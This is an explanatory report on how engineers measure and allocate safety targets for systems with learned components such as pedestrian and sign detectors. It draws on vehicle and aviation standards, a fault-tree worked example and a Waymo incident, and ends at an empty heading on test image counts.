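# Measuring the safety of systems built from machine-learning components

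## Systems built from learned components and what their safety depends on

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, train, medical device or road vehicle, is an engineered system whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers now build many of these systems partly from learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data rather than from written instructions, as older software did. For example, a car may use a learned detector to find pedestrians in its camera images. The detector's developers know its quality only as a statistic, for instance that it finds 97 of every 100 pedestrians in a test set. Passengers and pedestrians care how often the whole vehicle will hurt somebody. That rate is hard to work out from the detector's statistic because it also depends on other sensors, other software, the brakes, the weather and how other people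 behave.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

An automated vehicle illustrates the problem well because it contains many learned parts. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical design. Eight vision components, each specialised for a sensor or a detection task, send their outputs to a fusion module and to a module that maps the surroundings and locates the vehicle in them. Two planning components then choose the vehicle's path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Developers may also train the fusion, planning and control stages.

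A smaller version with a camera detector, a lidar (laser-ranging) detector, fusion, a planner and a controller is enough to trace the effects of one error. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), its detectors run ten times a second, and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If the brakes act without delay, the car needs 10² / (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, to stop. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, and the camera detector misses the pedestrian.

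Most of the possible outcomes are harmless. The lidar detector may still report the pedestrian, and the car then stops with room to spare. Both detectors may miss the pedestrian for half a second, during which the car travels 5 metres, leaving 15. The pedestrian may turn back to the kerb. But if the van is 9 metres ahead, a single missed cycle uses up 1 metre, leaving 8, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 2 metres per second. A collision can also happen when neither detector errs. Both report the pedestrian, but the fusion module discards the reports as clutter because the two positions disagree, so the planner never receives an obstacle to brake for. The detector's miss rate (the share of objects present that it fails to report) contains no information about distance, speed, the other channel or the fusion logic.

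### Hazard, failure, risk and reliability

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. The Eclipse Foundation's documentation of the same method distinguishes hazards from failures of single elements and from states of the environment. In the example, the hazard is a car moving too fast to stop for something it is not tracking. The missed frame is a failure of a single element, and the pedestrian's presence in the road, which affects whether harm follows, is a state of the environment.

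The definition of "failure" is less settled. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the one from aviation standards, an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines failure more narrowly, as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault in hardware or software. A detector that misses a pedestrian while its hardware and software work as designed has failed in the aviation sense but hardly in the Commission's. The regulation instead covers that case under "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault and includes missed detections as an example. When a learned component misses something, there is usually no such fault, so the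 aviation definition is more useful.

Risk combines how often a harmful event occurs with how severe it is. Delseny and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers also use the word for a model's average error over all the inputs it might receive. That average counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one unless the developer chooses an error measure that separates them. Reliability is the probability that an item performs its required function without failure, under specified conditions and for a specified period. It differs from safety because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, frequent harmless errors make a system less reliable without making it dangerous.

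Every such probability refers to some set of conditions. For an automated vehicle, these conditions are its operational design domain, which covers the weather, area, time of day and kinds of road that engineers designed it for. A safety case is the argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe within that domain. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to document a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published shortly before the adoption. They will also have to show that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

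### Why a deterministic network has a failure probability

Once its developers have frozen it, a trained detector does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input, so the meaning of its "failure probability" needs explaining. Decades ago, engineers argued over whether the term made sense for ordinary software. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a history with first-person accounts, one participant recalls that the hardest thing at the start was gaining acceptance, since contractors said their software did not fail. Engineers came to accept that the space of possible inputs is so large that failures can be treated as a random process, even though each one has a definite cause.

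Zhao separates two kinds of uncertainty here. Nobody knows in advance which inputs the system will meet, and the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures. The randomness lies in the first. Engineers describe it with an operational profile, the probability distribution of situations and inputs that a system meets in use. For a deterministic program the failure probability is then a plain sum:

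P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The program determines F(x), while its users and surroundings determine P(x).

The same network can therefore have different failure probabilities in different conditions. For example, two fleets might use a detector with identical weights that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. A fleet that encounters 90% of its pedestrians by day has an overall miss rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. A fleet that encounters only 40% by day has a miss rate of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%.

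Counting a program's defects does not give its failure rate. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. Finding a failure does not give the rate either. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an aircraft's terrain-warning system in which testers have found a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning sound too late. To compare the system's failure rate with a numerical limit, an authority still needs to know how often the fleet meets that combination.

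The profile alone can sometimes put a useful upper limit on how often a fault occurs. In another of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a fault in a small safety monitor can occur only for input values of 50 or more, which have a probability of about 0.0057. The fault therefore affects at most 0.6% of inputs, whichever of those values trigger it. Camera images have no such convenient boundary, which is much of why learned perception is harder to assess than a short program.

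Delseny and colleagues go further and call all machine-learned models stochastic by nature. They observe that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, treats software errors as purely systematic, and conclude that current software design standards do not apply to learned software. The practical point is fair, because a standard that requires engineers to find and remove the cause of each error is of little use when a known share of errors will always remain. However, the randomness comes from the sample of data used to train the network and from the inputs it receives, not from the frozen network itself.

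### Chains and redundant pairs

Two simple rules combine the probabilities of separate parts. In a chain, where the system works only if every part works, the success probabilities multiply. A chain of five parts that each work 99% of the time therefore works about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). The typical vehicle design above has thirteen parts: eight vision components, fusion, localisation, two planners and the controller. If the vehicle needed all of them every time, and each worked 99% of the time, it would work about 88% of the time.

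A redundant pair fails only if both parts fail, so if the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would together miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, provided that the fusion module acts on a report from either one. That policy also lets through false alarms from either detector. If each raises one in 1% of empty scenes, the pair does so in nearly 2%.

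Real systems mix the two arrangements. If a redundant pair replaces the first part of the five-part chain, detection, the chain's success rate rises from 95.1% to 0.9999 × 0.99⁴ = 96.0%. The detection stage now fails a hundredth as often, but the system's failures drop by only about a fifth because the other four parts are unchanged.

Both rules hold only if the parts fail independently, which is not the case when fog blinds two cameras at once. In the summary of the National Academies study, the committee compares an image classifier with 97.0% accuracy, a figure from a 2019 model, to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, such as per hour or per decision. If the two figures are treated as comparable, the product rule implies that six such classifiers would meet the baseline,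 since 0.03⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if all six fail on the same images, the error rate stays at 3%.

### Accurate parts in unsafe systems, and the reverse

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo automated vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation. According to its notice (NHTSA, 2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said that its technology detected the child immediately as the child began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company told the regulator that the injuries were minor, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

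If Waymo's account is right, a detector with a lower miss rate would have made no difference, because no camera on the car could see through the parked vehicle. But the planner could choose how fast to pass a row of double-parked cars beside a school. One crash does not make a system unsafe, and the braking removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy. However, a system that used the same detector with a planner that passed every school at 34 mph would be unsafe, even though its detection scores would still be excellent.

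A system can also be safe when its components are unreliable. *Safety* (2024), a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on software with learned components, gives Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure down, so the tank can be safe even with thinner, less reliable walls. A similar example in driving would be a shuttle that travels at 6 km/h and stops within a quarter of a metre. Its detector could miss a person in half of all frames and still have nearly thirty chances to notice someone 5 metres ahead. A bumper that cuts the motor on contact would limit the harm to anyone the detector missed in every frame.

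The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and putting the main effort into what happens after it errs. Error rates are only part of the reason. Accidents also come from unexpected interactions between parts that each meet their specification, from wrong assumptions, and from use outside the intended conditions, none of which the product rules cover.

### What the National Academies found

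The National Academies committee examined the same problem for vehicles, medical robots, power grids and other physical systems. Its findings are expert judgements based on what was known at the end of 2024, and it made no new measurements.

Finding 3-1 is that learned components have significant error rates because the sensors do not capture the whole environment and because the components are statistical by nature. Better training data can fill gaps, correct wrong labels and stop a component from relying on false cues, such as the snowy backgrounds one system used to tell bears from dogs. But it cannot supply information the sensors miss, such as the presence of a child behind a parked car.

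Finding 3-7 concerns assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. A vehicle should detect when it has left its operational design domain or when it faces a kind of object absent from its training, and the components that do this are often learned too. To estimate how well a novelty detector works, engineers hold back some unusual objects during training and test on them afterwards. The estimate is valid only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the vehicle will meet in use. They may not, because a classifier learns the features that separate its training classes and can mistake an object that is new in some other respect for a familiar one. Any calculation that relies on a vehicle recognising unfamiliar conditions depends on the assumption that the test objects resemble those it will meet.

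In Finding 3-8 the committee concludes that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use. Their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events, and good performance in one condition doesn't guarantee equally good performance in another. The day-and-night detector above is a mild example, with a miss rate that averages 2.8% but is 10% after dark. The committee wants developers to redesign components so that they keep verified levels of accuracy throughout the domain. This seems to conflict with its summary, which asks engineers to build systems that reach the required failure rate even though their components cannot. The two demands are compatible if "verified" means that the accuracy is known, rather than near-perfect. For example, a planner can slow down at night to allow for a 10% miss rate if someone has measured that rate.

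The National Academies committee saw the widest gap in system-level measurement. It contrasts learner-centric evaluation, which scores a model by itself, with application-centric evaluation, which assesses the integrated system where it will operate. The committee found little in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned components once they are part of a deployed system. Research Gap 9 therefore calls for application-centric methods that cover reliability, robustness (performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected) and resilience (recovery from unexpected conditions) across the system's whole life. Research Gap 10 calls for metrics and guardrails tied to specific performance variables, operating scenarios and tasks, because the committee judged that general performance metrics are not usually enough to evaluate safety.

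The committee attributes the missing metrics partly to the models' opacity, which makes it hard to connect a system's behaviour to a model's score, and partly to the vehicle's inability to detect when it has left its domain. It also outlines a better benchmark, in which designers would divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to bring the risk, harm multiplied by probability, below a set tolerance for a range of distributions over those scenarios, so that a component could not pass by doing well only in the most common scenario.

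## Choosing the safety measure and target for the whole system

The benchmark that the National Academies committee outlined depends on a tolerance for risk that somebody has to set. A limit such as "one in ten million" is meaningful only after an engineer decides what to count, such as crashes, deaths or failures of a safety function, and what to divide the count by. The choice of measure matters as much as the limit, because a system can pass easily on one measure and fail badly on another.

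### Events per hour, per mile or per demand

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from those that wait for a signal to act, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. A failure rate per hour suits flight control. The usual measure for the shutdown system is the probability of failure per demand, since a plant may run for years without needing it.

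A probability of failure per demand does not include how often demands arise, so an engineer multiplies it by the number of demands per hour to get failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues do this for pedestrian recognition software that fails once in 1,000 obstacles. In the city, where they assume one obstacle a minute, the software fails 60 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, where they assume one obstacle an hour, it fails once every 1,000 hours.

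Rates per mile suit transport, because people travel to get somewhere, but they change with speed. A car that crashes once in 100,000 hours crashes once in 2 million miles at 20 mph and once in 6 million miles at 60 mph. An operator that moved its fleet from city streets to motorways could therefore report a threefold improvement per mile with no change per hour. Calculating either rate also requires a record of the miles or hours travelled. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that public US crash reports on automated vehicles lack the miles travelled, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a rate.

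### Expected harm

A count of crashes gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. Expected harm corrects this by multiplying the rate of each harmful event by its average severity and adding up the results:

H = Σ rᵢ × sᵢ

Here rᵢ is how often event i happens per hour, and sᵢ is the average harm when it does, for instance in deaths.

Suppose engineers make a pedestrian detector more sensitive. The car hits fewer pedestrians, but it also brakes more often when nothing is there, and other cars run into it from behind. Pedestrian collisions average 0.3 deaths each, and rear-end collisions average 0.01. Over 10 million hours, the old setting leads to 4 pedestrian collisions and 10 rear-end collisions, for a total of 14 collisions and 1.3 expected deaths. The new setting leads to 2 pedestrian collisions and 30 rear-end collisions, so total collisions rise to 32 while expected deaths fall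 to 0.9.

Expected harm is therefore useful for choosing between designs, but it does not show who bears the harm, and calculating it requires deciding how many injuries count as much as one death. The 20 extra rear-end collisions will cause some neck injuries, which a count of deaths leaves out.

European guidance for automated vehicles uses a measure of this kind. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes how a manufacturer can estimate the residual risk in scenarios where a collision may be unavoidable, combine these risks into one figure and compare it with a threshold. The figure can cover deaths, injuries or property damage. The ETSC, a European road-safety body, wants the minimum safety level to account for both deaths and serious injuries.

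### Comparison with a human or an existing system

Comparing a new system with an existing one avoids the need to set an absolute level of acceptable risk, because society already tolerates the existing system. Railways have long used this approach. According to Delseny and colleagues, the French principle GAME ("globally at least equivalent") allows a new system if its differences from a similar existing one neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones. European rail rules also let an applicant follow a recognised code of practice or carry out an explicit risk analysis.

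The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria but, under the rule as quoted in the JRC guidance, must take into account any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. The regulation, as the Commission adopted it in 2022, included a footnote suggesting an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death per 400 million kilometres.

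A "safer than a human driver" test is difficult to set because it requires choosing which human drivers to compare against. The average record includes drunk and speeding drivers. If such drivers do 2% of the driving and crash fifteen times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 15 = 1.28 times everyone else's. A machine that only matched the average would crash 28% more often than an ordinary sober driver. The roads and weather must match too, since a fleet confined to slow streets in dry weather should do better than the national average. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list building a like-for-like human baseline among the main complications of any such test.

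A comparison also carries over any faults in the baseline. The ETSC wants the criterion set above the safety level in recent accident data, because automated driving should help meet the EU's targets for reducing deaths rather than preserve the status quo. The JRC suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

### A ceiling for each failure condition in aviation

Civil aviation limits each dangerous outcome separately. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator ties the highest acceptable probability of a failure condition to the severity of its effects:

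| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

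The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA can accept a calculated value up to three times the limit in the table.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ for all the systems together. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

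The 10⁻⁹ limit thus applies to each failure condition separately, and it depends on the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred of them. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, flies 90 million hours in total. One catastrophic condition at the limit would produce an expected 0.09 events over those hours, which fits the FAA's description of an event not expected in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred conditions at the limit would produce nine. If the aircraft had 300 such conditions, all of them could meet the limit and the expected number of catastrophic events could still be as high as 27.

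The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because service experience has been acceptable when engineers combine them with fail-safe design. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

Some equipment has no probability limit. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for testing cabin safety equipment against the table, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. This is a useful precedent for any hazard whose exposure nobody can estimate.

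### Targets in industry and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition gives each a band of permitted failure probabilities, with separate bands for functions that act at most once a year and for those that act more often or continuously:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
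|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that fails on one demand in ten and receives one demand a year fails about once in 100,000 hours.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D by their severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved can avoid harm. For random hardware failures, the 2018 edition sets a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at levels B and C, though the target is only a recommendation at B, and level A has none. These targets cover failures such as a burnt-out memory chip, but not cases where a detector misses a pedestrian while its hardware is working perfectly.

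ISO 21448 covers cases like the missed pedestrian. It leaves the developer to define and justify an acceptance criterion and sets no universal number. Delseny and colleagues describe an example from the standard's first edition, which concerns automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, and the hazardous event, such as braking for no reason, must be less probable than that. The criterion then determines how much driving data they need.

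ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is the newest of these documents and the most cautious about general targets. It explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. It calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

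Even a manufacturer with a good vehicle-level criterion lacks a standard way to derive a detector's required performance from it. In an interview for UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala calls this an open question. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.)

### Why software gets a level of rigour instead of a probability

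The hardware figures above don't apply directly to software. Chips fail at random as they age, and engineers can estimate the rate from many identical chips, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it allows "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking. Aviation has five levels of development assurance, from E to A, which become stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

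This is a reasonable compromise for conventional software. Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, but a strict process removes most mistakes, and engineers can in principle correct any that remain. The probability calculation then includes failure rates for the hardware but not for the software, which is only assigned a level.

No development process, however strict, removes every error from a learned component. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue that the functional safety standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. An engineer who treats a learned detector as ordinary software therefore assigns it no failure probability, even if tests show that it misses 3% of pedestrians.

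One response is to keep learned components out of safety-rated software. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the European rail software standard accepted AI only at level 0, below the four safety levels. They propose instead that the specification state an acceptable error rate for the learned model, as specifications do for hardware. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests keeping fixed requirements on inputs and outputs and also estimating a failure probability for each range of inputs.

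Putting an error rate in the specification is the better approach, but learned detectors fail differently from chips. Two chips of the same type usually fail at different times, whereas cars with the same detector will all miss the same pedestrian when given the same image. The specification should also state the operational profile on which the error rate is based. Process still matters, because careless labelling can corrupt both the training data and the test results.

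Learned components often take over work from people, and the older calculations left out human errors too. The FAA considers it currently infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. The analysis assumes that the pilot responds correctly if a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A learned replacement for the pilot would have a measured error rate, so it could appear less safe in the analysis even if it made fewer mistakes than the pilot.

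### Two systems with equal expected harm

Suppose two automated taxi fleets each drive 10 million hours a year, and each causes one death a year on average. Fleet A has the same risk in all conditions. Fleet B is safer than A most of the time but much more dangerous in heavy rain at night, which accounts for 1% of its hours. Fleet B causes 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour in those conditions and about 5.05 × 10⁻⁸ the rest of the time. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 5.05 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷, the same as A's.

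For the comparison with people, we assume that human drivers cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour overall and 6 × 10⁻⁷ in heavy rain at night.

| Measure | Fleet A | Fleet B | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per hour, all conditions | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 | No |
| Risk relative to humans, all conditions | Half | Half | No |
| Deaths per hour in heavy rain at night | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
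| Risk relative to humans in heavy rain at night | One-sixth | About 8 times | Yes |

A ceiling on the death rate distinguishes the fleets only if the rate is calculated over the right hours. Averaged over all driving, Fleet B's deaths in heavy rain at night come to 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below a ceiling of 10⁻⁷. But Fleet B would exceed a ceiling of 10⁻⁶ per hour *spent in heavy rain at night*. Aviation's limits are averages over flight hours, and ISO 26262 generally sets weaker requirements for rare situations, so both can allow higher risk in them.

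Knowing where the risk is also makes it easier to remove. If Fleet B stops running in heavy rain at night, it runs 1% fewer hours and halves its expected deaths. It is then about twice as safe as Fleet A, which has no such easy fix.

Suppose that Fleet B's weakness is a group of people instead of the weather. Its detector often misses wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the pedestrians the fleet encounters but half of the deaths. Each encounter is then 99 times as deadly for a wheelchair user as for any other pedestrian. Keeping the fleet in the depot when it rains would not remove this risk. An overall accuracy figure also hides it. Madala notes that a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy may detect people at different rates depending on their age group or clothing.

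### The dispute over a single score

One overall score has advantages that its critics sometimes underrate. It lets engineers accept twenty more rear-end collisions to prevent two pedestrian collisions. It also counts every death on the road, including those from hazards that nobody listed. Separate ceilings for each hazard cover only the listed hazards, and their total depends on how finely someone has divided the list. This matters for automated vehicles because, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues, current standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles.

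Yet Koopman and Widen are also among the main critics of the single score. They object that total risk can fall while some of it moves onto other people. The blog post *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly treats lower net harm as the minimum requirement and asks developers to also avoid "risk hot spots". It adds that a good average describes past performance, and that a faulty software update can make later performance worse.

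The same disagreement arises over rail's GAME principle. The French decree that Delseny and colleagues quote requires the *overall* level of safety to be at least equivalent, which would permit trade-offs, but their own summary of the principle forbids any increase in existing risks, which would rule out most trade-offs.

A ceiling on the risk to each group can lead to more deaths overall by ruling out a system that is safer on average. Suppose human drivers in a city cause two deaths a year, 0.02 of them among wheelchair users, and an automated fleet would cause 0.6, with 0.3 among wheelchair users. Accepting the fleet would prevent 1.4 deaths a year overall but multiply the risk to wheelchair users by fifteen, and all the benefit would go to other people. A single score based on total deaths would favour the fleet and hide this trade-off.

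The most defensible arrangement uses both measures. A regulator sets ceilings for a short list of situations and groups, then uses expected harm to compare the designs that meet them. The list should be fixed in advance so that nobody can pass by redrawing the categories, and each ceiling should apply per hour in the situation or per encounter with the group. How strict the ceilings should be depends partly on how quickly developers can fix a violation. In the example, holding back the fleet while the detector is retrained would lead to about 0.35 additional expected deaths if retraining takes three months, and seven if it takes five years.

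## Dividing the system target among components

All the parts of a car, including the planner and the brakes, share one limit on collisions per hour, so the developer of a pedestrian detector needs a smaller limit that applies to the detector alone. Engineers usually derive it from a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harmful event and branches down through the failures that could cause it.

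### Working down a fault tree

The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. At an OR gate, any one of the lower events causes the upper one, as in a chain, so the probability of the upper event is approximately the sum of the lower probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, all the lower events must happen together to cause the upper one, as in a redundant pair, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

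Suppose pedestrians step out in front of a taxi about once every ten hours, and the operator accepts at most one collision with them per million hours. A collision requires both a pedestrian stepping out and the car failing to stop (an AND gate), so the car may fail to stop on at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ of these occasions.

The car fails to stop if it does not detect the pedestrian, if it plans the wrong manoeuvre or if its brakes fail. This is an OR gate, so the three budgets must add up to 10⁻⁵. The engineer might give 8 × 10⁻⁶ to detection, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to planning and 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the brakes. Detection fails only if the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian. If we again assume that the two sensors fail independently, each may miss √(8 × 10⁻⁶), or about 0.3%, of the pedestrians who step out.

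The tree determines how the budgets combine, but the engineer chooses the shares. The camera could have a budget of 1% if the lidar had one of 0.08%, since the product is the same. A sensible split depends on what each part can achieve and what a test can show. Engineers then calculate from the parts up to the harmful event to confirm that the budgets meet the target.

Several groups now extend these budgets, which conventionally cover only hardware, to learned components. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues start with a structured search for hazards, build a quantitative fault tree and end with a limit on the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot. They call their approach the most practical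 solution for now, because they think it is too early to expect a definitive one.

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, described a similar process in a 2024 concept paper. The applicant first specifies the model's inputs and outputs precisely and lists the ways it can fail. The applicant then chooses metrics that conservatively estimate the probability of each kind of failure, adds a margin for data the model has not seen, and works out how later processing changes the result. Next, the applicant looks for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually common, finds a way to deal with them, and finally sets the safety requirements.

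EASA admits in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more study. Its guidance is also still changing. EASA proposed a set of detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, and took comments on the new issue until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds more autonomous applications and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

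### An aircraft approaching a "No Entry" sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the most complete published example of such a derivation, for an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If a simple rule confirms that there is a sign, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

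Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and kept its main figures. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft therefore travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking, or 66 metres in total. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. The network processes about ten images a second, or 12 in that time.

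The pilot is still the main safeguard and is supposed to see the sign without help. A faulty alert therefore counts as a minor failure condition, for which the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over an average four-hour flight. Dmitriev and colleagues allocated a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the learned sign detector. They then halved that figure because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the probability that the detector fails to confirm any given sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

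Pai found that the original tree mistakenly treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if the equipment had stopped working. But the crew can also receive no alert while the camera, the network, the controller and the warning system are all running normally, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai's tree therefore has a separate event for the learned component's insufficient performance. Following standard practice, it still leaves out logic errors in the conventional software.

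### From the sign to the single image

A budget of one failure in 5,000 signs is of little use by itself to someone training a network that looks at one image at a time. The confirmation rule relates missed images to missed signs. In Pai's version, the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the alert fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

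If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget at p ≈ 0.124.

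Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9 on the test data, and keeps the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as a margin. A network that misses one sign in ten would be alarming on an aircraft by itself, but the rule in theory reduces the component's miss rate to one in 20,000.

Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed a miss rate of 0.19, almost twice as high. According to Pai, they required only 5 detections out of 12 and used the Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial, with little justification, although they acknowledged that the binomial was more precise. The lower threshold explains much of the difference, but not all of it. It takes eight misses instead of seven to block an alert, but with p = 0.19 the binomial formula still gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the budget. The highest miss rate that meets the budget at this threshold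 is about 0.172.

Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" for the 12 images of an encounter by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses, which gives 0.187, or just over two misses out of twelve. This requirement doesn't fit well with the others. Taken literally, it allows at most two misses in any encounter, but a network with a 10% miss rate has three or more in about 11% of encounters even when its errors are independent.

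### How many test images

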